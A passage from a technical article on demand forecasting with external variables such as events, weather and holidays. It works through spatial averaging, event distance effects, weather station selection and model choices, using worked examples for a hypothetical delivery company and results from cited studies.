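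That explanation doesn't fully fit the Terminal 5 results, where the text reduced the error by 17 pickups on days without an event but by only 9 on event days. Part of the gain may therefore come from the day after a concert, when the network has to account for pickups after midnight and an unusually high count the day before. The text was also less useful in the study's other network, where the error on Barclays event days was 118.7 with the text and 119.0 without it.

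The descriptions may also leak information that wouldn't have been available at the time of the forecast. One Terminal 5 listing includes the words "Sold Out", which the venue may have added after a real forecast would have been issued. The listings were collected afterwards, so it wasn't possible to check what each page contained at the issue time.

### Language models that read event listings

The 2018 New York study predates large language models. Its network had little chance of recognising a band that appeared only once in the data, because the cleaning step removed such names. Larger models have often learned such names in pretraining. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 correctly labelled "Brooklyn Nets vs. Dallas Mavericks" as an NBA basketball game from the title alone.

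They used GPT-4 both to summarise listings and to predict the next day's taxi pickups and drop-offs at the Barclays Center. On event days, its MAE was 66.3 trips, compared with 80.7 for gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, which had the event topics as inputs. Giving GPT-4 the number of events cut its error by 30%, and adding the original descriptions cut it by a further 25%. The test events took place in 2014 and 2015, years before GPT-4 was trained. Its training data may have included information about how popular a performer later became, so the test probably overstates its accuracy on future events.

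Newer systems often use the language model only to read the event information, and a separate model makes the forecast. *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on online shopping in four countries between January and August 2025. Its language model summarised planned promotions, holidays and seller incentives, which staff had recorded in inconsistent text with typing errors. About 38% of the event days had two or more events.

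The table shows how adding the summaries changed the MAE during event periods, for their own forecasting model and three others.

| Forecasting model | 1 day ahead | 4 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| EventCast | −57% | −83% |
| ChronosX | −24% | −66% |
| OneFitsAll | +9% | −11% |
| iTransformer | +29% | −42% |

For forecasts one day ahead, when recent sales were still a good guide, the same event information helped some models and hurt others. The percentages reported here come from the study's detailed results, and its text gives larger reductions for EventCast. The study compared forecasts that used event information only with forecasts that used none. Plain indicators for the same promotions might have produced much of the gain, so the results don't isolate how much the language model added. The events studied were promotions and holidays, and concerts may affect demand differently.

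Language models can also misread event information. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, concludes that results depend heavily on how well the model extracts this information and how stable its scores are. The internet-traffic system addresses this by running the model three times on each post and repeating the process if the answers disagree. For the delivery company, the most practical use of a language model is to fill in the event record. A person can then check the venue, times and category before they affect a forecast.

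### Google I/O, an event with a fixed pattern

For some events, a list of dates is enough. *ARIMA_PLUS*, published in October 2025, includes an example that forecasts daily views of the Wikipedia page about Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The BigQuery tool was trained on data from 2017 to 2021 and forecast 2022. Without the conference dates, it treated the yearly spikes as anomalies and removed most of them, so its forecast for May 2022 contained only a small rise.

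In the second version, the tool had the dates of four past conferences (2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021) and the 2022 conference. Google had cancelled the 2020 conference because of the pandemic.

| Measure | Without dates | With dates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 66.0% | 34.8% | 47% |
| MAE | 1,303 views | 548 views | 58% |
| RMSE | 2,171 views | 818 views | 62% |
| Mean squared error | 4,711,596 | 669,358 | 86% |

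The 86% improvement in mean squared error and the 62% improvement in RMSE are the same result, because mean squared error is RMSE squared. The results cover only three days, 8 to 10 May 2022. The paper calls these the days around the event but lists the conference date as 11 May, so either the test period excluded the opening day or one of the dates is wrong.

Google I/O is especially easy to forecast. It takes place about once a year under the same name, on a date Google announces in advance, and it interests a similar group of people each time. The forecast is also for traffic to a page about the event itself, so the spikes are much larger than ordinary traffic. The tool only has to find past spikes and repeat their smoothed size on the right date. A concert at the arena, by contrast, may be the performer's first in the city, and its effect on meal orders is much smaller relative to normal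 variation.

### Events without a precedent

When a type of event is new, the model has no data on its past effect, but it can use data from similar events. The internet-traffic system sorts events into groups at several levels, from about ten broad ones such as "sports" to 10,000 narrow ones such as football semi-finals with a particular team. The forecast for a semi-final between two teams that have never met can then be based on other matches, including earlier ones with either team.

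The delivery company can do this on a smaller scale. Suppose 20 past events at the arena added an average of 250 orders, with a standard deviation of 100. For the arena's first video-game tournament, 250 is a sensible first estimate, but the company should expect an error of about 100 orders. Expected attendance can reduce that error. At 0.02 orders per visitor, a tournament with 5,000 visitors would add 100 orders.

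Both methods fail when a new event affects orders differently from past ones. A city's first marathon might bring 50,000 spectators, but they would be spread along 42 km, and road closures could stop couriers from reaching customers. Applying the arena's rate would give a forecast of 1,000 extra orders on a day when the number of deliveries might fall.

A planner who has seen the route can make a better estimate. The system in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* automates part of this work. Its agents look for notes on similar events, then size the correction by comparing actual demand in a matching past period with the usual level. A first marathon has no matching period, so the company should leave the decision to the planner. It should save both the model's original forecast and the planner's correction, so it can compare them with the actual orders and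 see whether the correction helped. This record will also give the model its first example of a marathon.

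## Matching each variable to the area being forecast

A model that forecasts each zone separately needs a value of every external variable for each zone, but data sources rarely supply values for those exact areas. The delivery company might forecast orders for 16 districts, but its weather feed may have only one rainfall figure for the whole city. Public holidays apply to the whole state, and a concert takes place in one building. A variable's spatial resolution is the size of the area over which one value applies.

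| Source | One value covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Public holiday | A country, state or municipality | From one town to a whole country |
| Rain gauge | The spot where it stands | About 20 cm across |
| Weather radar | A radar cell | Often 1 km across |
| Weather forecast on a 0.1° grid | A grid cell | 11 × 7 km at 50° north |
| Reanalysis on a 0.25° grid | A grid cell | 28 × 18 km at 50° north |
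| Concert or match | A venue | One building, with effects that fade with distance |

A gauge measures one spot accurately, but a storm can miss it by a few streets. A grid value is an average over the cell, so it flattens heavy local rain. If the company trains its model on gauge readings and then forecasts with grid values, the model will rarely receive the large rainfall amounts it was trained on. Grid values may almost never reach a 5 mm threshold that worked well with the gauge.

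### Averaging the weather over an area

When a zone contains several weather stations or grid points, the usual input is a weighted mean:

zone weatherₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … , with a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Each w is the weather at one location, and each a is that location's weight. The weights sum to one, so if every location is at 20 °C, the average is also 20 °C. Keisler and Brégère give this formula for French electricity demand, with larger weights for densely populated areas. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) also uses population weights to produce one weather series for each grid zone.

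Population only approximates demand, so the delivery company can do better by weighting each area by its share of last year's orders. A district full of students, for example, may order far more meals per person than other districts. The best weights may also change during the day. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Load Forecasting via Representation Learning of Geo-distributed Meteorological Factors*, suggest that weather in the city centre may matter more during working hours and weather elsewhere more in the evening.

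Degree days, wet/dry indicators and other transformations should be calculated for each district before averaging. If 10 mm of rain falls on a quarter of the city and none on the rest, the mean is 2.5 mm, and an indicator calculated from that mean would mark the whole city as wet. Averaging the district indicators gives 0.25, the share of the city that had rain.

A zone smaller than a grid cell takes the cell's value. Interpolating between neighbouring grid points makes the map smoother but can't recover a storm that the grid has averaged out.

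### A storm over 4 of 16 zones

Suppose the 16 districts each have 100 orders on a dry day, and each millimetre of rain lowers the log of orders by 0.02. One evening 10 mm falls on four districts and the rest stay dry. Orders in each wet district fall to 100 × exp(−0.2) = 81.9, and the city total is 1,527.

The company's feed gives only the city mean, 2.5 mm, so the model forecasts 100 × exp(−0.05) = 95.1 orders in every district.

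| | Actual orders | Forecast from the city mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wet district | 81.9 | 95.1 | 16% too high |
| Each dry district | 100 | 95.1 | 5% too low |
| City total | 1,527 | 1,522 | 0.4% too low |

The city's mean rainfall works well for ordering packaging for the whole city but poorly for deciding where to send couriers. A single rain gauge would be worse for both. Depending on its location, it would record either 10 mm or nothing, so the forecast for the city would either fall by 18% or stay the same, when demand actually fell by 4.5%.

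The forecast city total is slightly too low because the exponential curve flattens as rain increases, so concentrated rain reduces orders less than the same amount spread evenly. The error grows in more extreme storms. If 40 mm fell on one district, the city mean would still be 2.5 mm, but the forecast total would be 1.5% too low and the forecast for the wet district would be more than double the actual number of orders.

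The choice of weights affects the forecast when the wet districts are also the busy ones. If the four wet districts normally have 40% of the city's orders, equal weights still give a rain input of 2.5 mm, and the forecast total is 2.6% too high. Weighting by orders raises the input to 4 mm and brings the forecast to within 0.5% of the actual total.

### One value copied to every zone

To train a model on all 16 districts, the company could copy the city's rainfall into each district's data. A year of data would then have 5,840 rows instead of 365, but still only 365 rainfall values. If it rained on 50 days that year, the training data would still include only 50 rainy days.

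As with pooling shops to estimate a holiday effect, the extra rows average out random variation within districts but not variation that affects the whole city on the same day, such as a televised football final or a fault in the app. Suppose the unexplained variation in the log of a district's orders has a standard deviation of 0.15, made up of 0.09 shared by the whole city and 0.12 specific to the district. Using the same rough calculation as for the rain effect in a single district, the uncertainty is:

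- 0.15 / √50 = 0.021 with one district
- √(0.09² + 0.12² / 16) / √50 = 0.013 with 16 districts
- 0.15 / √800 = 0.005 if the software wrongly treats all 800 rainy district-days as independent

The last figure would make the company far too confident in its estimate. Splitting the data at random for testing causes a related problem, because the model can train on some districts and be tested on others from the same rainy day. The company should keep all 16 rows for a date in either the training set or the test set.

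Districts can still respond differently to the same rain, as the RideBench benchmark found for ride-hailing areas. On a wet day, an office district might lose lunch orders while a residential one gains dinner orders. The company can use the copied value to estimate a separate coefficient for each district, but each estimate would have the larger uncertainty of 0.021. Partial pooling, as with holidays, would move the 16 estimates towards their average.

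### Regional holidays

A forecast for one district needs only the holidays that apply there. A national forecast needs to combine regions that are on holiday with regions that aren't. The natural input is the share of normal demand in the regions on holiday:

holiday shareₜ = s₁h₁ₜ + s₂h₂ₜ + …

Each s is a region's share of demand on an ordinary day, and h is 1 if the region has a holiday on day t and 0 otherwise.

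All Saints' Day is a public holiday in five of Germany's 16 states, including the three most populous, which together have about 57% of the country's population. A national yes/no indicator treats the day as either a full holiday or an ordinary day, so with a coefficient of −0.30 the forecast falls by 26% or not at all. Using the population share of 0.57 as the input instead gives a fall of 16%. Calculating each state separately and adding up the results gives 15%, so the share is a good approximation.

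Some holidays apply to only one city. Augsburg's, on 8 August, matters a great deal to a bakery there but hardly affects German electricity demand. *Spatial Meteorological, Socio-Economic, and Political Risks in Probabilistic Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts national electricity demand in 24 countries. It classifies calendar effects as national because countries typically set their own holidays. This is reasonable for most of the 24, but it loses information in Germany and Spain, where many holidays are regional.

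Each state's weight should be its share of the demand being forecast. Population is a sensible weight for meal deliveries, but a state with a lot of heavy industry may have a much larger share of the country's electricity use than of the country's population. The company should calculate the shares from ordinary days before the forecast period, because the holiday changes them.

A holiday can also affect places that don't observe it. Shops in Bavaria close on 1 November, while those across the border in Hesse open as usual and may gain Bavarian customers. The forecast for a shop near the border could include a second input for the share of people within, say, 30 km who have the day off.

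School holidays vary even more by region, which helps a model separate their effect from that of the season. German states stagger their summer holidays, so on many days in July and August a model covering several states can compare states where schools are closed with states where they are open. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) uses separate school holiday dates for each of 14 regions of Great Britain.

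### Distance from an event

An event affects many zones by different amounts. One input can describe this for each zone and hour by adding up all current events:

event input = sum of (attendance × distance factor × time factor)

A common choice for the distance factor is exp(−distance / L), where L sets how quickly the effect fades. With L = 1 km, the factor is 0.37 at 1 km and 0.14 at 2 km. The time factor follows the pattern of arrivals or departures. For taxi pickups after a concert, it might be 1 in the first hour, 0.5 in the second and 0 after that. The table shows the input for a concert with 12,000 visitors.

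| Distance from the arena | Distance factor | First hour after the end | Second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 0.61 | 7,280 | 3,640 |
| 1 km | 0.37 | 4,410 | 2,210 |
| 2 km | 0.14 | 1,620 | 810 |
| 4 km | 0.02 | 220 | 110 |

If each unit of the input adds 0.02 pickups, the zone 500 m away gets 146 extra pickups in the first hour and the zone 4 km away gets four. The effects of events on the same evening add together, so a zone between two venues receives part of both crowds.

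The event input fits best in a model where events add a fixed number of trips. If the model predicts the log of demand, the input multiplies each zone's usual demand, so the model could predict more extra trips for a busy zone 2 km from the arena than for a quiet zone next to it.

The company has to choose L from its own data, for instance by trying 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 km and keeping the value that gives the lowest error on events the model hasn't seen. It probably needs different values for different services, because people will walk a few hundred metres to find a taxi, while a restaurant delivers over several kilometres.

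Straight-line distance can be misleading. A zone across a river may be 500 m from the arena but half an hour's walk away. Police may also close the streets next to a stadium, so that most pickups happen a few blocks further out and the effect rises with distance before it falls. If there are enough events, separate coefficients for distance bands such as 0–500 m and 500 m–1 km can capture this rise and fall. The New York taxi study forecast demand only in a small box around each venue, so it didn't need to model distance, but its results can't show how far the effect reached.

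### Choosing weather stations

For weather, there is much more evidence about which locations to use, nearly all of it from electricity. Hong, Wang and White (2015), in *Weather station selection for electric load forecasting*, developed an automatic method because a utility that forecasts many parts of its network can't choose stations for each one by hand. *Combining Weather Stations for Electric Load Forecasting* (2019) describes the steps:

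1. Fit the same demand model once for each station, using only that station's temperature, and rank the stations by how well the model fits.
2. Average the temperatures of the top two stations, then the top three, and so on. Each average is a "virtual station".
3. Forecast a separate validation year with each virtual station and keep the one with the lowest error.

With 11 stations, this takes 11 models for the ranking and 11 for the validation. Testing every combination would take 2,047.

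The method gives the chosen stations equal weights. *Combining Weather Stations for Electric Load Forecasting* tested seven alternatives on data from a US utility with 11 stations. One gave higher-ranked stations more weight, such as 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for four stations. Another used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sets of weights found so far. Averaging the demand forecasts from all the methods worked best across 18 zones, but it reduced the error by only 0.6% on average and by 3% in the best zone. The genetic algorithm had the lowest error for the utility's total demand but did worse than equal weights on average across the zones, possibly because it fitted the validation year too closely.

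The same paper cites an earlier finding that weighting stations by economic output or electricity use was not necessarily better than weighting them equally. A forecaster with a few well-chosen stations therefore has little to gain from refining the weights.

Another option is to give the model each station as a separate input, but neighbouring stations have nearly identical temperatures. Suppose demand rises by 2% per degree and two stations are 5 km apart. Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.01 fit the past almost as well as 0.06 and −0.04. With the second pair, a fault that makes the first thermometer read 1 °C too high raises the forecast by 6%. *A Hybrid Model for Forecasting Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2022) reduces this risk for Great Britain by using a few stations that are far apart. Some are in densely populated areas, and others are near large amounts of wind and solar capacity because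 local generation reduces the demand the grid operator has to meet.

When a forecast covers a small area, there is often no weather station nearby. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found that many studies of local electricity networks use the national average weather or the weather in one major city, such as Dublin. Weather may look less useful in these studies than it would with local measurements.

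### Gridded weather in 14 British regions

Gridded weather forecasts show the average weather in a region, how much it varies within the region and where the extremes are. Browell and Fasiolo tested whether the detail beyond the average improves forecasts of net load, which is electricity consumption minus the output of local wind and solar plants. They used weather forecasts issued at midnight, which were available by about 06:00, to forecast the following day in 14 regions. Their data run from 2014 to 2018, and they used the final year for testing.

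The first model used the temperature at the region's most densely populated grid cell. The second added regional averages of wind, sunshine and rain, with wind and sunshine scaled by installed capacity. The third added population-weighted temperature and measures of variation within the region, such as the maximum sunshine and the standard deviation of wind speed. The table shows an error score for the predicted range of demand, where lower is better.

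| Weather inputs | All regions | London | High-solar region | North Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at one point | 0.134 | 0.055 | 0.106 | 0.324 |
| + regional averages | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.127 |
| + variation within the region | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.125 |

Adding the regional averages cut the score by about 40% overall. The reduction was around 10% in London, which has little local generation, and 60% in North Scotland, where wind capacity exceeds peak demand. Part of the improvement may come from electricity prices, which the second model also received. But adding wind and sunshine to a simpler model without prices improved it by 33%, so the weather probably accounts for most of the improvement.

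The extra spatial detail made no significant difference overall. It helped in two regions, hurt in three and had no clear effect in nine. The study compared detailed weather with good regional averages, so it doesn't show that a single weather station is enough. Browell and Fasiolo note that other methods might extract more from the same grid.

### Learning the weights

A neural network can learn how much weight to give the weather at each location while it learns to forecast demand. Zhou and colleagues did this for two Chinese cities, using temperature and humidity from reanalysis data on a 0.25° grid. City A's 18 grid points differ in altitude by only 13 m, while City B's 20 range from about sea level to 1,590 m.

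The network treats the grid points as a graph that connects neighbouring points. In each layer, every point combines its own values with those of its neighbours, using learned weights. A final step condenses the map into a short list of numbers, which the demand model takes as input along with the calendar and the last seven days of demand. Training adjusts both parts together, so the weather summary keeps whatever helps predict demand.

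The table shows the MAPE for day-ahead forecasts. Station selection here means the method from Hong and colleagues' paper, applied to grid points.

| Weather input | City A, flat | City B, mountainous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66% | 3.96% |
| Every point as a separate input | 3.77% | 4.12% |
| Plain average | 3.56% | 4.25% |
| Station selection | 3.56% | 3.86% |
| Learned from the map | 3.40% | 3.62% |

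In City A, each of the 18 points alone gave a better forecast than no weather data. In City B, 16 of the 20 points gave a worse one, and the plain average raised the error by 7%, probably because much of it came from mountain areas with few electricity users. In both cities, entering all the points as separate inputs did worse than using no weather data, which is consistent with the problem of near-identical stations.

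The learned version reduced the error by 5% in City A and 6% in City B compared with station selection. Its advantage was largest during long hot spells and sudden temperature changes, when conditions also differed most across the city. The points that most affected its forecasts tended to lie in districts with high economic output, or in one case in a farming area. All the tests used reconstructed past weather, so the gains may be smaller with actual weather forecasts, especially if those forecasts get the differences between valley and mountain wrong.

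Keisler and Brégère had a neural network learn the weights for 32 French weather stations instead of using the fixed weights that the grid operator, RTE, recommends. The inputs were weather forecasts from Météo-France. The learned wind average was almost the same as RTE's. For temperature, one of the better networks learned two averages, one close to RTE's and another that moved in the opposite direction.

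The learned weights reduced the MAPE from 1.95% to 1.85%, but only with a daily correction based on recent errors. Without that correction, they appear to have done worse, at 3.50% against 2.99%. The uncorrected results are hard to interpret because an energy-saving campaign changed French demand during the test period. The evidence for learned weights is therefore fairly strong for a mountainous city but weak for a country with sensible fixed weights.

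### Errors that many buildings share

Forecasts for single buildings contain large random errors, which mostly cancel when a utility adds up thousands of them. Errors in the weather input don't cancel if all the buildings use the same grid cell. For n buildings, the error of the average is roughly:

√(shared error² + individual error² / n)

In *Forecasting residential heating and electricity demand with scalable, high-resolution, open-source models*, Lee and Drouin (2026) estimated hourly electricity and gas use for residential buildings in the US Mid-Atlantic region, using weather data from a 0.25° reanalysis. They summed the estimates both with all buildings taken from the same hour, as in a real grid forecast, and with each building taken from a different time, so that shared errors could cancel too.

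| Total for 2,500 buildings | Electricity, MAPE | Heating, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Different hours | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Same hour | 28.8% | 24.6% |

With different hours, the error fell to 1.1% and 0.8% for 10,000 buildings. This is about half, as the formula predicts when no error is shared. With the same hour, most of the error was shared.

Lee and Drouin blame the coarse weather data and expect higher-resolution data to reduce the error substantially, but they didn't test this by running the same model with finer data. The coarse data is unlikely to explain the whole error. Even if each degree changed electricity use by 5%, the temperature would have to be wrong by nearly 6 °C to cause an error of 29%. Their inputs also left out holidays and recent demand, so anything else that changed use across the region in a given hour would appear as a shared error. Running the model with data from a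 few local weather stations would be an easy way to find out how much the weather data contributes to the error.

### When finer data stop helping

Finer weather data help only if they show the rain in the right place. Weather forecasts often predict a shower correctly but place it several kilometres away. In the example with 16 districts, suppose 10 mm of rain is forecast for four districts but falls on four others. The demand forecast is then wrong in all eight, with too few orders where the rain was expected and too many where it fell.

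| Rain given to the model | Error in city total | WAPE by district | RMSE by district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct districts | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| City mean everywhere | −0.4% | 7.3% | 7.9 orders |
| Four wrong districts | 0% | 9.5% | 12.8 orders |
| No rain | +4.7% | 4.7% | 9.1 orders |

The misplaced forecast gives the right city total but the worst district forecasts. By RMSE, the detailed forecast beats the city mean only if it gets at least three of the four wet districts right. By WAPE, however, ignoring the rain beats using the city mean, because a forecast of 100 is exactly right in the 12 dry districts. A company that judges its rain data by district WAPE alone might discard an input that nearly eliminates the error in its city total.

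A compromise is to average the rain forecast over each district and its neighbours. The averaging area can grow with lead time, from a few kilometres for the next hour to the whole city for two days ahead. Comparing past rain forecasts with radar would show how large the area needs to be. Errors in location matter less for temperature, which usually varies smoothly across a flat city.

Smaller zones also have fewer orders, so random variation becomes a larger part of each count. If customers order independently, the count in a zone with 100 expected orders will typically vary by √100 = 10, or 10%, while the count in a zone with four expected orders will typically vary by two, or 50%. The table divides a city with 1,600 orders into equal zones and shows the error that would remain even if the company knew the expected number of orders exactly.

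| Number of zones | Expected orders per zone | Lowest achievable WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 2% |
| 16 | 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 4 | 39% |

With 400 zones, 10 mm of rain lowers a zone's expected count from 4 to 3.3, a change far smaller than the usual random variation. A model can still estimate the effect by pooling many zones, but even a perfect rain map would barely change the measured error for any one zone.

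*Exploring the impact of spatiotemporal granularity on the demand prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested how zone size affects ride-hailing forecasts in Chengdu, China. The study used a month of DiDi data, with about 230,000 orders a day, and no weather inputs. It divided the city into hexagons with sides from 200 m to 2 km, and the day into periods from 15 minutes to two hours. As the zones and periods grew, the mean absolute percentage error first fell and then rose. The best of the 36 combinations used 30-minute periods and hexagons with 800 m sides, each covering about 1.7 km².

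Small zones had unstable counts, while large ones mixed areas with different travel patterns. Larger zones also reduced the number of training examples, from about 445,000 at the best setting to 21,500 with 2 km hexagons and 90-minute periods. The best size will differ in other cities, and it would probably change in Chengdu with more than three weeks of training data.

A lower percentage error in a larger zone doesn't necessarily make the forecast more useful. A driver can't act on an accurate forecast for an area that takes 20 minutes to cross. To compare zone sizes fairly, a company can add up the small-zone forecasts across the area in which it assigns drivers, then measure the error there.

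The hexagons are also far smaller than the cells of most weather grids. The study area covers 733 km², slightly more than one 0.25° reanalysis cell at that latitude, so hundreds of hexagons would share the same few weather values. Liu and colleagues suggest using small zones in the busy centre and larger ones in the suburbs. The rain input could keep a resolution of several kilometres in both, and the model could include a separate rain effect for the centre if the data support one.

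## Fitting a forecasting model that uses external variables

Once the delivery company has a value of every external variable for each district and day, it needs a model to turn these values into a forecast. The usual choices are regression with autocorrelated errors, additive models, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. They differ mainly in how flexibly they fit the shape of each effect to the data. Flexibility is useful for estimating the effect of rain, which has hundreds of examples in the data, but risky for Christmas, which has only three.

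### Regression with autocorrelated errors

The basic regression treats each day's error as unrelated to the previous day's. In practice, if Sunday's orders were higher than the calendar and the weather can explain, Monday's probably will be too. Regression with autocorrelated errors, also called dynamic regression, keeps the basic equation but gives its error term, now written n, an equation of its own:

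nₜ = φnₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here n is the part of demand that the regression does not explain, φ is the share of n that carries over to the next day, and e is new random variation. The software estimates φ and the β coefficients together.

Suppose the regression gives 300 orders for Tuesday, and Sunday, the last complete day, was 10% above its regression value. With φ = 0.6, the model carries 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of that deviation forward two days. This raises Tuesday's forecast by 3.5%, to 310 orders.

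A similar-looking model, often called ARIMAX, uses yesterday's orders themselves as an input. *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models* explains that the effect of an external variable then depends on both β and φ. If a holiday has a coefficient of −0.30 and φ is 0.6, the model also lowers the next day's forecast by 16% and the following day's by 10%, even if customers return to normal immediately. In a model with autocorrelated errors, the holiday effect applies only to the holiday itself. *Dynamic regression*, a guide from Utrecht University, therefore advises checking how a program combines the two parts.

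Regression models work well for a single series with a few years of data and a handful of inputs, and their coefficients are easy to interpret. But the forecaster has to specify thresholds and interactions by hand. The usual forecast ranges are also too narrow when an input such as rainfall is itself a forecast, because they don't include the error in that forecast.

### Additive models with smooth curves

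An additive model replaces β × temperature with a curve, f(temperature), whose shape comes from the data. Zimmermann and Ziel built their model of European electricity demand this way:

demandₜ = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(hour of day) + f₃(hour of week) + f₄(hour of year) + holiday curves + errorₜ

The full model has two temperature curves, one for temperature smoothed over about a day and the other over about two weeks. It also includes surfaces that let the daily pattern change with the season, and a slowly changing level to account for economic conditions. An autoregression on the errors serves the same purpose as φ above.

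Each curve is a sum of small overlapping bumps, and the model estimates the height b of each bump. To stop the curve from following every random wiggle, it minimises:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of (bᵢ₊₁ − 2bᵢ + bᵢ₋₁)²

The second term penalises changes in slope. For example, heights of 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 lie on a straight line and add nothing, while heights of 0, −0.10, −0.05 and −0.15 zigzag and add 0.045λ. A larger λ gives a smoother curve, and the software chooses λ from the data.

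Because the model is still linear in its coefficients, fitting several years of hourly data takes seconds. For a quarter of the 24 countries, Zimmermann and Ziel's forecasts, made weeks to a year ahead, were about as accurate as the grid operators' own day-ahead forecasts. The forecaster can also plot each curve and check whether it makes sense. The main limitation is that the model includes only the interactions that someone has specified.

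Prophet is a simpler additive model, which *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) describes as the sum of a trend, seasonal patterns, holiday effects and an error. It builds the seasonal patterns from pairs of sine and cosine waves, by default ten pairs for the year and three for the week. It treats each day in the window around a holiday as a separate holiday with its own coefficient. Prophet assumes that these effects are independent, so it does not use a large drop on Good Friday to estimate the effect of Easter Monday.

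Prophet has no autoregressive part, so last week's holiday does little damage to next week's forecast if the history is long and the holiday list is complete. But Prophet also reacts slowly when orders have been unusually high for several days, so it suits forecasts for next month better than forecasts for tomorrow. Taylor and Letham compared it with four automatic methods on the daily number of events created on Facebook. The other methods overreacted to the year-end dip, and Prophet had a lower error at every lead time up to 180 days. Prophet's yearly pattern probably explains much of that advantage, and the comparison covers only one series.

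### Gradient-boosted trees

Tree models have no built-in way to represent time, so the company has to include past data as columns in a table. Each row describes one district on one day, and the last column is the target.

| District | Day | Orders 7 days earlier | Average of last 4 same weekdays | Rain forecast | Holiday | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Tuesday | 372 | 380 | 2 mm | 0 | 391 |
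| Harbour | Tuesday | 118 | 121 | 9 mm | 0 | 140 |
| Centre | Thursday | 415 | 420 | 0 mm | 1 | 311 |

A tree divides the rows with yes/no questions, such as whether rain exceeds 5 mm, and gives all rows in the same final group, or leaf, the same value. Gradient boosting adds up the values from hundreds of small trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose the forecasts for holidays are 120 orders too high. The next tree splits the rows on the holiday column and lowers those forecasts by a tenth of the error, or 12 orders. Another tree then removes a tenth of the remaining 108. After 20 such trees, the error is down to about 15 orders.

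Tree-based models learn thresholds and interactions without the modeller having to specify them. For example, if a tree splits first on whether a day is a workday or a day off and then on rain, it has a separate rain effect for each type of day. Missing values and inputs on very different scales also cause little trouble.

The lead time determines which past orders can go into the columns. Monday's count is still incomplete at 18:00, so if the company forecasts the following Monday then, the latest Monday count it can use is from 14 days before the forecast date. The company can train one model for each lead time, or add lead time as a column and fill in each row with the past orders available at that lead time.

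Tree-based models also handle growth poorly. If no district had more than 500 daily orders in the training data, the trees can hardly forecast 600. Using orders divided by their recent average as the target largely solves this, because the forecast then scales with the district's current order volume.

### Neural networks with known-future inputs

A neural network can produce the whole coming week in one pass, using the planned holidays and predicted rain for each day. TiDE, which Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE*, introduced, does this in four steps:

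1. A small network compresses each day's external variables into a few numbers, for both past and future days.
2. An encoder combines these with past orders and static variables into one summary.
3. A decoder turns the summary into a list of numbers for each future day.
4. A final small network combines each day's list with the external variables for that same day and gives the forecast.

The model also adds a direct linear projection of past orders. Step 4 connects Thursday's holiday indicator more directly to Thursday's forecast, so the indicator is less likely to get lost in a summary of the whole period.

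Das and colleagues tested step 4 by inserting artificial 24-hour events into electricity data. Some events roughly tripled demand and others halved it. After one pass through the training data, the version with the direct route was slightly better during the events shown. The difference was larger after the events, when forecasts from the version without that route stayed distorted. With full training, the two versions might differ less.

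"Long-term Forecasting with TiDE" tests the TiDE model on data from M5, a forecasting competition with over 30,000 series of Walmart sales. Adding static variables and promotions to the calendar inputs lowered the competition's error score by 4%, from 0.637 to 0.611.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses more computation to determine which inputs matter. At each time step, a small network scores every input and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Rain could have a high weight on a Saturday and a low one on a Tuesday. A recurrent layer then processes neighbouring time steps in order, and an attention layer gives weight to the most relevant earlier steps, such as the same hour a day before. The model outputs a low, middle and high forecast for each period.

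In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, replacing the changing weights with fixed ones raised the error of the high forecast by an average of 4.1% across four datasets. Removing the attention layer or the recurrent layer raised it by over 6% on average. These components make the model slow to train. On the ride-hailing data that Zhu and colleagues used, the model took 176 minutes to train, compared with 8.5 minutes for TiDE.

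### Few holidays, extreme rain and irrelevant inputs

With only three examples of a holiday, a regression can at least estimate one coefficient and shrink it towards zero or towards similar holidays, as Prophet's prior does. Tree models may be unable to isolate the holiday. LightGBM, a popular boosting program, by default requires at least 20 rows in each leaf, and one district has only three Christmas rows. Pooling 16 districts gives 48 rows, which is enough for a leaf, but they still cover only three Christmases. A neural network can memorise the three examples along with whatever else happened on those days. Zhu and colleagues' training data for Seoul bike rentals covered less than a year and included eight holiday periods, and a log-linear regression had a lower error than TiDE, a neural network. The bike service also closed more often in the test period, so the shortage of holidays may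 not be the only reason for the difference.

The model families differ more in their predictions for extreme rain. Suppose a bike-rental company's wettest training days had about 40 mm, and rentals on those days were 45% of normal. For a day with 80 mm, a regression with a coefficient of −0.02 per millimetre predicts exp(−1.6) = 20% of normal. A tree model puts the day in the same leaf as the 40 mm days and predicts 45%. An additive model usually extends its curve in a straight line, with a slope that may depend on one or two storms. A neural network also gives a prediction, but no data constrain it.

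No evidence supports any of these predictions. The tree's prediction is the most cautious, and capping rainfall at 40 mm makes the other models behave much like the tree. Before using a neural network, the company can train it several times from different random starting points and compare the forecasts for a hypothetical 80 mm day. If the forecasts differ widely, the company should cap the rainfall input.

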